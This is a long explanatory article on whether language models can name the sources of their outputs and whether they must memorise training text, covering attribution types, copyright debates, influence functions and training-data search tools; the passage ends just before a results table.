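# Whether language models can attribute their outputs to sources, and whether reproducing sources is inherent to them

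## What it means for generated text to have a source

A large language model is a program, like the one inside ChatGPT, that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. In research on these models, attribution means identifying the sources behind the text they produce. That text usually comes without provenance, a record of which source a passage or claim came from, though some products add citations. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. Whether a generated sentence has a source, and in what sense, depends on how the model produces it.

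### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word on average. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate to come next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright by a computer scientist and a law professor, write this as a function:

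f_θ : V^j → P(V)

Here V is the vocabulary, j is the number of tokens in the input, and P(V) is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model whose training text included fairy tales would probably give "time" the highest probability. A separate sampling procedure picks one token from the distribution. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token. Others involve some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The program adds the new token to the input and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete.

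The θ in the formula stands for the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Developers set them by training. They run the model over an enormous amount of text (OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the company's datasets as trillions of tokens) and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

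L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

Everything the model retains from its training text is in the weights that result.

### Weights and context

The content of a model's answer can come from its weights or its context. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers. The context consists of the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes data that shapes a model in training from data that it receives as input during use.

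A document in the context leaves the weights unchanged. The model encodes it in activations, temporary values that exist only while the program runs. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) therefore calls this "activation memory". Knowledge in the weights, by contrast, is available in every conversation, and correcting it may require expensive retraining, as Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

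It is harder to tell whether a claim in a finished answer came from the context or from the weights. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a working test that counts content as contextual if the context entails it, and as coming from the weights otherwise. The test is easy to apply, but it sorts claims by what they assert rather than by what caused them. If a document in the context entails a claim, the test counts that claim as contextual even if the model would have produced it from its weights without the document.

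Cases where the context and the model's memory disagree are more informative. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) put false statements about familiar things into the context, such as that grass is purple, and then asked for the colour. They varied only how authoritative the statement sounded, from "definitely purple" to an unverified rumour. One model they tested, the 7-billion-weight version of the open Qwen2.5, gave the context's answer 90% of the time under the authoritative wording and 14% of the time under the weaker one. Putting a document in a model's context therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer will come from that document.

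### Two kinds of attribution

Not every sentence needs a source. Wührl and colleagues give "grass is green" as a statement that needs none and newsworthy claims as ones that clearly do, with a large grey area between. Where a claim does need one, tying it to evidence that supports it is called grounding. (Philosophers use the same word for the unrelated question of how symbols get their meaning.)

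The word "attribution" covers two relationships that researchers long studied in separate fields. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave them the names now in use. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a claim, whether or not the model used it. Contributive attribution identifies the source that caused the output, meaning that the output would have been different without it.

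Checking corroboration means comparing a claim with a source. The strictest check requires the same words in both. Looser checks allow paraphrase, or test whether the claim follows logically from the source. In an informal version, a person judges whether "According to P, s" is true, where P is the source and s is the claim. None of these checks involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model had produced it.

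Checking whether a source contributed to an output requires a leave-one-out test, which compares the output with what the model would have produced without that source. Worledge and colleagues define the test for training data, comparing a model trained on a dataset D with a model trained on D without the source s. One can measure how much less probable the original answer becomes, or whether its meaning changes. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without s answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", s contributed to the original answer, because the new answer no longer supports the old figure. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", s did not contribute, because only the unit has changed.

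The same test works on the context, where it needs no retraining. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) collects an answer with all the supplied information present, then several more with one piece withheld. However, this test misses the influence of information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. Training data has the same problem on a larger scale. If a thousand pages contain a fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though together they are the reason the model can state it.

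An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds. A user asks when the Aldermoor Bridge opened. A search tool places a page from the county archive in the context, and the model answers "1931" and cites the page. The page does give 1931, so the citation passes any test of corroboration. When the question is asked again with the page removed, the model still answers 1931, because the date was common in its training text. The page supports the claim, but the model could have produced the claim from its weights alone.

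Suppose instead that the weights hold no reliable date for the bridge, and that the search tool fetches only an article about a different bridge by the same engineer, which opened in 1931. The article never mentions Aldermoor. The model answers 1931 with the article in its context and 1934 without it. Citing the article would correctly identify what led the model to its answer, but would give the reader no evidence for the date.

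Both situations occur in real systems. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation of the first sort "post-rationalised" and gives the example of a model that already has Berlin as the capital of Germany and then finds a document that agrees. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often something like this happens. They replaced a fact in the fetched passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. Answers that gave the false fact had come from the passages, and those that gave the original had come from the weights. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the weights. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation.

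These percentages depend on the set-up. For one model the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The method also detects only cases where the weights and the passage conflict and the answer follows the weights. In ordinary use the passage and the weights often agree, and then either could be producing the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a different procedure and found roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

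The evidence that a text can influence an output without supporting it comes mainly from studies of training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) estimated which training texts most affected the factual answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. When the model correctly placed the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top-ranked text was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The researchers also trained the model for one extra step on individual texts. Sentences that state the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average, while texts their method picked as influential raised it by 0.90%.

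Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw a similar pattern in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. Of the sentences ranked most influential for a fact linking two things, such as Paris and France, 66% mentioned only one of the two and 19% mentioned both. Such rankings are estimates, since nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring method, which Sindlinger and colleagues think gives too much weight to very short sentences. Chang and colleagues also found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact in larger models, but even in their largest model the two rankings still differed considerably.

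### Why fluent text may have no support

The sentence "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1934" reads just as well if the model gets the year wrong. It is still probable English about a bridge, and training rewards probable text. Every term in the loss function is the probability of a token given the tokens before it, and no term measures whether evidence supports a statement.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a mathematical result. They assume training text with no errors at all, and ask how often a model fitted to it will still produce false statements. Their approach is to compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of recognising one. Using the model's own probabilities, they build a classifier that sorts valid statements from random errors in an even mixture of both. The two error rates are then related as follows:

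error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after this stage of training. The classifier can do little better than chance on facts that follow no pattern and appear nowhere in the training text. These facts also have far more wrong answers than right ones, so the bound comes close to 1. Birthdays are their main example. In May 2025 they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format.

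A model can escape the bound by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training documents, but neither would be a good model of language. Developers also train models further after this first stage, when they can choose what to reward. The training method in *GenProve* (2026) penalises answers whose cited evidence doesn't support the claim. This makes evidence part of the objective, though the method rewards corroboration. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiments, rewarding correct answers alone did not make citation more honest. Models trained that way attached citations after the fact about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often.

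### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

A text can also have a source in a more literal way, when its wording comes from a particular document. If the model has no archive page in its context but answers the question about the bridge with three paragraphs that match the page word for word, the wording can only have come from the weights.

Drawing on machine learning research, Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms for such cases for a legal audience. A model has memorised a piece of training text if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is therefore always regurgitation, and both require the model to have memorised the text. The year 1931 alone doesn't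 qualify, because it isn't a substantial portion of any document.

Memorisation is a property of the weights and arises in training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when the model answers. A company can stop regurgitation to users by adding a filter that blocks copied passages, but the memorised text stays in the weights. A failed attempt at extraction doesn't show that the text is absent, since a different prompt might have produced it. Researchers measure memorisation mostly through extraction because they cannot read passages directly off the weights, so their counts can miss memorised text.

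The terms became contentious in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost verbatim for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the user's intention affects only whether the reproduction is called extraction, since the text was in the model before anyone typed a prompt.

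Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, think this goes too far. They argue that attempts at extraction add information themselves, as when researchers drew passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. They accept that weights carry information about the training text but deny that this makes the model a copy of it, much as an encrypted file is arguably not a copy of a book if nobody holds the key. OpenAI likewise describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "copy". The objection about extraction is strongest when a long prompt yields a short continuation, and much weaker when a few words yield pages.

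When a model has memorised text, both kinds of attribution can also lead to the same document. Worledge and colleagues suggest that if a training document matches an output exactly and strongly influenced it, that is a good sign of memorisation.

### Four questions

Determining whether language models can attribute their text to sources, and whether they inevitably reproduce those sources, requires answering four questions with different evidence.

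- Can a bare model, with only its weights and a prompt, name the sources of what it writes?
- Can a system built around the model do so? A system may include a search tool, an index of the training text or a program that checks citations, and it may find supporting sources without finding the ones that caused the answer.
- Do the weights store source text, and how much of it?
- Must they? Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that the amount a model memorises follows from choices its developers make in training. Haviv and colleagues cite theoretical work in which even simple learning problems cannot be solved unless the model retains some information about its training examples, though several of those proofs do not establish what that information is.

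## The argument that training erases the record of sources

A common explanation for missing sources is that incorporating documents into a language model's weights during training destroys the information the model would need to name them.

### What happens to a document in training

Suppose a developer trains a model on text that includes a page from the county archive about the Aldermoor Bridge. Some of the information that identifies the page may be lost before training begins. OpenMined's 2025 position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* points out that data collection often fails to preserve source information. The web address usually survives, because most large text collections derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that stores it. Standard training still leaves the address out. According to Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025),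 in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, models then process all content as equivalent samples, so a joke about Apple's chief executive counts the same as his biography. An author's name reaches the model only if it appears in the text, for example in a byline.

A program then cuts the text into tokens and packs tokens from several documents into fixed-length sequences. A sequence can begin in the middle of a document, which may separate a byline from the paragraphs below it. Developers also usually shuffle the data, so the archive page may sit between a recipe and a football report.

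For each sequence, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the loss. It averages the gradients of a batch of B sequences and moves the weights a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇L_i(θ_k), summed over i = 1 to B

The new weights include the archive page's contribution, but only as part of a sum. That contribution also depended on the weights at the time, θ_k, which all the earlier documents had shaped, so the same page would have had a different effect at another point in training.

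OpenMined calls this the addition problem. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers were added. If the 1 and the 6 were written side by side instead, both would remain visible. Tracing every route by which a document could have affected the final weights is infeasible, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of training steps. OpenMined also describes a "copy problem", in which an owner who hands over a copy of some data loses control of what the recipient does with it. Because of these two problems, owners can't see which answers draw on their data or withdraw it from answers they object to.

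### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. Models learn from text that mostly carries no label saying who wrote it or where it appeared.
2. Training adds the effects of all documents together in the same weights, and nobody can recover the separate contributions from the sum.
3. A model answers by predicting tokens from those weights. If a user asks for a source, the reply is another prediction, and the model looks nothing up.

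Conclusion A: a bare model cannot reliably say where a claim came from.

4. Any system built on the model still produces its answers by prediction.

Conclusion B: no system built on the model can reliably say where a claim came from.

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, come closest to defending all of it. They compare a language model with an index, which points to a page the reader can open. A model, they argue, has to dissolve the boundaries between its sources before it can generate anything. They therefore call the loss of provenance "structural", meaning that it follows from the mechanism and no change to the interface will remove it. In their view, retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and places them in the context, helps only partly, because the model then blends the fetched passages into its own answer. But they recommend systems that keep an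 index alongside the model, so they stop short of conclusion B.

### Parrots and blurry pictures

Parts of the argument are older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Emily Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) criticised proposals from Google to answer search queries with text from a language model. It gives the example of a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. The relevant pages come from governments, charities and predatory companies. The model might blend text from any of these and then link to one of them, and nothing in its design would ensure that the link matched the text.

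An example from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, shows the difficulty with asking the model directly. A system gives 1891 as the year of Stanford's founding. Asked for its source, it might produce "The Stanford University About page", but it might equally have produced "Wikipedia" or "The Onion", and the user would still have to find the page and read it. (Stanford was founded in 1885 and enrolled its first students in 1891.)

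Shah and Bender returned to the subject in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), which separates two possibilities. An answer that comes straight from a model may have no source, because the model recombined fragments into something that no document contains, or it may have a source that nobody can trace. Training has erased the record of a source only in the second case.

The best-known analogy for this loss comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in the New Yorker in February 2023. In the passage quoted by *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, Chiang compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. He says it keeps much of the information on the web, but anyone looking for an exact sequence will find only an approximation. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a computer science blog, prefers a comparison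 with orange juice concentrate, because training removes the randomness from human writing and generation adds randomness back.

Chiang's analogy explains why a model can keep the gist of a page and lose its details. It is wrong about exact sequences, since models reproduce some passages word for word. Compression by itself also doesn't explain why the sources are missing. A JPEG file can carry the photographer's name in a separate field however blurry the picture is, so if the name is missing, somebody left it out or removed it.

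### The provenance problem

*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how this loss could affect scholarship. A researcher asks a model to help draft a paragraph, and the result closely follows the ideas of an obscure paper in the model's training text, Smith (1975). The researcher has never read the paper and the model doesn't mention it, so the researcher, acting in good faith, doesn't cite Smith.

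The researcher may get credit for Smith's idea, while Smith gets none. Disclosing the use of a model, even with every prompt attached, addresses only the researcher's undeserved credit. If García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller fixed the error in 1981, later readers who see the idea without Smith's name are also unlikely to find either paper.

How much blame the researcher deserves depends on how Smith's ideas got into the answer. A researcher who pasted her article into the prompt was careless. If a search tool fetched the article, the source can be traced. The new problem arises when the ideas come from the model's weights, because the connection to her article may then be invisible to everyone involved. In *Provenance Anxiety*, Berry quotes Earp and colleagues' explanation, from a 2025 correspondence piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that training "distributes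 the influence of its source across billions of interdependent parameters".

Earp and colleagues accept that Smith's article may have had no influence on the output. One obscure article has a weak effect on any given output, and a model with good general knowledge of the field might have produced her idea without it. They see a stronger case for influence when a paper is well known within a small field and an answer repeats its main ideas, because the paper probably did shape that answer.

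*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance*, a blog post replying to the correspondence piece, objects that academic citation records priority, meaning who published first, and was never a record of influence. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it. Wolfgang Pauli never published the idea, but he seems to have had it earlier and to have done most of the key calculations, and there is evidence that Yang had read a letter Pauli wrote about it.

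This reply doesn't weaken Smith's claim to a citation, because under a rule of priority she deserves one even if the model reached her idea by chance. It also makes the researcher's task easier, since finding out who published first requires only a literature search, not knowledge of what happened inside the model. Earp and colleagues suggest such a search themselves. A search would not help anyone who needs to know whose work the model drew on, for example to pay them.

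Another reply is that people lose track of their sources too. Psychologists use the word cryptomnesia for mistaking a remembered idea for a new one. Earp et al. describe a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her, and passes on her idea as advice. Berry argues that complete attribution was always a myth, since a list of everything that shaped an article would be longer than the article. *on citations ai and not reading* (2025) adds that scholars use references partly as signals, and that the deeper problem is whether they read the works they cite.

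Earp and colleagues answer that models turn forgetting a source from an occasional accident into a regular feature of research, and that we can blame a forgetful colleague but not a program. The comparison with human forgetting shows that losing track of sources isn't unique to language models, but it doesn't refute the claim that a model on its own can't name its sources.

### Missing labels

Ordinary training text carries few source labels, but developers decide whether to include them. Gao and colleagues took each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, which was already available, and put it in front of the text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language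 Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that such labels can hurt performance when the prompt gives the model little information.

The experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way can name its sources. Gao and colleagues calculated the loss only on the documents' own tokens, so the model was never trained to predict a label. A domain name also identifies a website rather than an author, and the page may be a copy of something first published elsewhere. Still, if a label is missing because nobody put it in the training data, its absence is little evidence about what models can learn. Shah and Bender themselves argue from the principle that a model cannot learn what is not in its data. That principle explains why a model trained without source labels can't name its sources, and it suggests adding the labels to the training data. *DebugLM* (2026), for instance, also says that the link to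 sources disappears once training has compressed the data into weights, and responds by training source tags into the model.

### What survives in the weights

The arithmetic in the addition problem is correct for two numbers and one total. But a model has billions of weights, and a sum of long lists can keep more information about its parts than a single number does.

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether a model retains any trace of when it learned something. The researchers further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in six stages, each on facts about a different set of famous people. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations could then distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including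 people not used to fit the classifier. With some extra training, the model itself could report the stage with about 80% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

So adding documents together did not erase everything about their origin, but the surviving information was coarse. It indicated one of six stages, each covering thousands of people, and neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. Ordinary training shuffles its documents, so it has no such stages to detect. Identifying one archive page among billions of documents is also far harder than identifying one of six stages.

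Memorised passages are a clearer exception. If a model outputs three paragraphs of the archive page word for word, an ordinary text search can find the page. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that models repeat memorised phrases even in unrelated contexts, leaving detectable traces of the training data in their output.

There is also evidence outside the weights. A developer who has kept the training documents can try to estimate the result of a leave-one-out test without retraining the model. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, in Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, report that such estimates can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow.

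The premise that a named source is only another prediction is true, but every correct answer from a model is also a prediction, so the premise does not show that the named source is wrong. A model that attributes "It is a truth universally acknowledged" to Jane Austen is usually right, because its training text pairs those words with her name many times. Most claims have no such pairing, so Conclusion A holds for most claims and for models trained in the usual way, with exceptions for famous texts and possibly for models trained to name their sources. Even the correct answer about Austen does not show which copy of the novel, or which essay quoting it, the model learned the line from.

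### From the model to the system

Conclusion B doesn't follow from conclusion A, because a system can keep records that the model inside it lacks. Scholars with a poor memory for sources solve the same problem by taking notes.

When a system retrieves documents, their addresses stay outside the weights, and an ordinary program can attach them to the answer. According to Creative Commons, Anthropic's Claude system splits the retrieved documents into numbered chunks, and the answer cites the numbers of the chunks that support it. An optional feature copies the quoted passage from the file into the answer, so the model cannot alter its wording. The model can still pick an unsuitable passage, but the reader can check it.

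Qadri and colleagues are right about the narrower claim that the reader mostly sees the model's rewriting of the fetched pages. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, points out that one answer can draw on training text, fetched documents, databases and other tools. A link to one of these leaves the others unrecorded. Systems can thus offer corroborative attribution even though contributive attribution to the training text remains difficult.

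Hardinges and Bejan (July 2026) reject the idea that missing attribution is an inevitable side effect of the technology. They cite research from the AI Disclosures Project, which found that leading models with web search gave no attribution in more than 30% of responses. Its researchers concluded that "attribution gaps result from design choices, not simply technical limitations", because some systems did much better. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of gap in about 14,000 real conversations, and defines it as the difference between the relevant pages a system reads and the pages it cites.

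This is good evidence about fetched pages, where the system had the address and left it out, but weak evidence about the weights. Hardinges and Bejan concede that even when researchers find an influential training example, it is unlikely to have its author's name attached.

Bejan works at OpenMined, which raised the addition problem, and the two positions are compatible. OpenMined regards the mixing of all documents in shared weights as a design decision. It proposes keeping common skills such as grammar in ordinary weights and putting facts that belong to particular sources in separate stores, which their owners could switch on or off. OpenMined says the assumption that networks can separate such skills from such facts still needs testing. Its estimates of the loss in accuracy come partly from a much simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, where training separate models on dissimilar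 portions of the data and averaging them lowered accuracy from 98.69% to 96.29%.

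## Tracing an output back to training documents

A developer who has kept the training documents can look among them for the ones an answer depended on. If D is the full training set and f is the quantity of interest, usually the log-probability of the answer, the leave-one-out test for a document s measures

effect of s = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without s)

Nobody can run this test for every document behind a large model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and each would need its own training run. Even limited checks take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on retraining to confirm its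 attributions. A single retraining may also mislead because, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, the result is very sensitive to chance in the training process and may change for reasons unrelated to the missing document.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of the test without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates how the weights would shift if one training example counted very slightly more or less, then extends that trend in a straight line to complete removal. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of example z on output f as

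I_f(z) = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z then changes f by about −I_f(z)/N, where N is the number of training examples.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the minus sign is there because training on z pushes the weights in the opposite direction. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. A push from z moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but very little where it curves steeply, because larger shifts there would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore turns the push into an estimated shift of the weights. ∇f(θ) describes how the output responds to a small shift in each weight.

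A model with one weight is enough to show the calculation. It predicts y as θ times x, and its loss is half the squared error. The three training examples are (x = 1, y = 3), (x = 2, y = 4) and (x = 1, y = 1). The loss is lowest at θ = 2, so the model predicts 6 for x = 3. The aim is to calculate how much this prediction depends on the first example.

- The output gradient is 3, because the prediction rises by 3 for every unit of θ.
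- The Hessian is the average of x² over the three examples, (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, so its inverse is ½.
- The gradient of the loss on the first example is x(θx − y) = 1 × (2 − 3) = −1.

The influence is −3 × ½ × (−1) = 1.5. Dividing by the number of examples, three, gives 0.5, so removing the first example should lower the prediction from 6 to 5.5. Retraining on the other two gives θ = 1.8 and a prediction of 5.4.

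| Example removed | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The estimates are slightly off because removing a third of the data isn't a small change. With thousands of examples, the error would be negligible in a model this simple. The second example, in the middle row, has zero influence even though it lies exactly on the line the model learned, because the other two examples produce the same line without it.

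### Making the calculation affordable

In a language model, the main obstacle is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates H with much smaller matrices. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of H per layer. It builds each block from two small matrices, one describing the inputs to the layer and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total. A program can invert the two matrices separately. The eigenvalue correction then adjusts the estimated curvature in each direction using measured gradients.

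Grosse and colleagues used this method to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models used before had 300 million. To save effort, they considered only the layers that process each token separately and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later checked this shortcut on a tiny model. The attention layers held 25% of the weights analysed and accounted for 14.5% of the total influence, so leaving them out loses some of the influence, but not much.

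Each candidate document also needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much compute as the original training, for every question. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to run a keyword search first and consider only the 10,000 best matches, which misses any influential text that uses different words. The other was to compress the gradients of many questions until hundreds fitted in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, still only a fraction of the training data.

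TracIn does without H. It uses copies of the model saved at several points in training, and adds up the products of two gradients:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_k ∇L(z, θ_k) · ∇L(z′, θ_k), summed over the saved copies k

Here z′ is the question with its answer and η_k is the size of the training step. The product is positive when a step that lowered the loss on z would also have lowered it on z′. TRAK keeps a correction for curvature but reduces the computation it takes by treating the trained model as a simple linear model whose inputs are compressed gradients. *TRAK* (2023) tests the method on a language model given extra training on short article abstracts. The task was to find the abstracts that expressed facts the model could state only after that training.

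### Where the estimates fail

The influence formula assumes that training has brought the weights to the one point where the loss is lowest. This assumption fails for large networks because developers stop training before the loss settles, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. The usual fix, damping, adds a small amount of curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but the result now approximates what would happen if training continued from the final weights, with z counting slightly more and a penalty for moving far from the present model. Grosse and colleagues accept that this is a poor match to leaving a document out from the start. They checked EK-FAC's accuracy against the effect of this continued training because retraining would have taken too much compute.

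Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and partly to uncertainty about whether training had converged. Their more basic objection is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

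Sindlinger and colleagues built a test where they knew which sentences the methods should find. They deleted the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. In those cases, the first model's success depended on the deleted sentences, so a good method should rank them highly.

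The results varied widely with the subject. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the deleted set, compared with at most 35% for facts. A simplified version of EK-FAC did best on grammar, and a different approximation, TrackStar, did best on facts. A method that ignores curvature, like TracIn, was the weakest throughout. For the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", all ten of the top results from an ordinary keyword search came from the deleted set, while no influence method got above 30%.

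These models were small. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 ranked most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The ranking may be correct in some of the other cases, because a text can influence an answer without stating the fact, but nobody can tell how many without retraining the models.

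Different methods can also attribute the same output to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about whose data mattered. This is a practical problem for any scheme that pays authors based on influence scores.

### Searching for identical text

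A text search doesn't use gradients. The OLMoTrace tool, which Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, finds passages in the training data that match parts of an answer word for word. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds.

The search is fast because the developers first build an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase isn't there, its closest match is next to where it would have been, so a single search from each position in the answer finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears in the training text.

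The tool discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps those made up of the least common tokens. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' tests. For each run it fetches up to ten documents, then ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document averaged 1.82.

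In one example, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in a web page that the user could open and judge. In another, the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits.

Liu and colleagues caution against treating such documents as causes of the output, or as evidence for it. Suppose "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1931" appears in both the county archive and a tourist guide. The tool finds both, but the match doesn't show which one the model learned the sentence from. The model may have learned the date from a third page with different wording and written a sentence that happens to match. When more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool shows a random ten, so the page that most influenced the output may not be on the list.

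The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupts the match and the short pieces in between occur in many files.

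### Ranking documents by support

A different kind of search looks for documents that support an answer, whatever their wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with facts that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places, events and other things that don't exist. They then further trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and variants of them, and asked five short questions about each article. An attribution method received the model's answer and had to find the article it came from.

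They measured success with Recall@10, the share of answers for which the right article, or a faithful paraphrase of it, appeared in the first ten results. To catch methods that only recognise a topic, they added "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts that answered the questions. They also asked each question in four altered forms: with many content words replaced by unrelated ones and a key supplied, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly.

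Both of their methods use information from inside the model. SteerFuse compares the activations that a document produces with a rough representation of the answer, and combines the result with ordinary text similarity. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers whose source is known, with the anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. The table gives Recall@10 averaged over the nine models, alongside the best of eleven existing search methods, chosen separately for each model and form of question.

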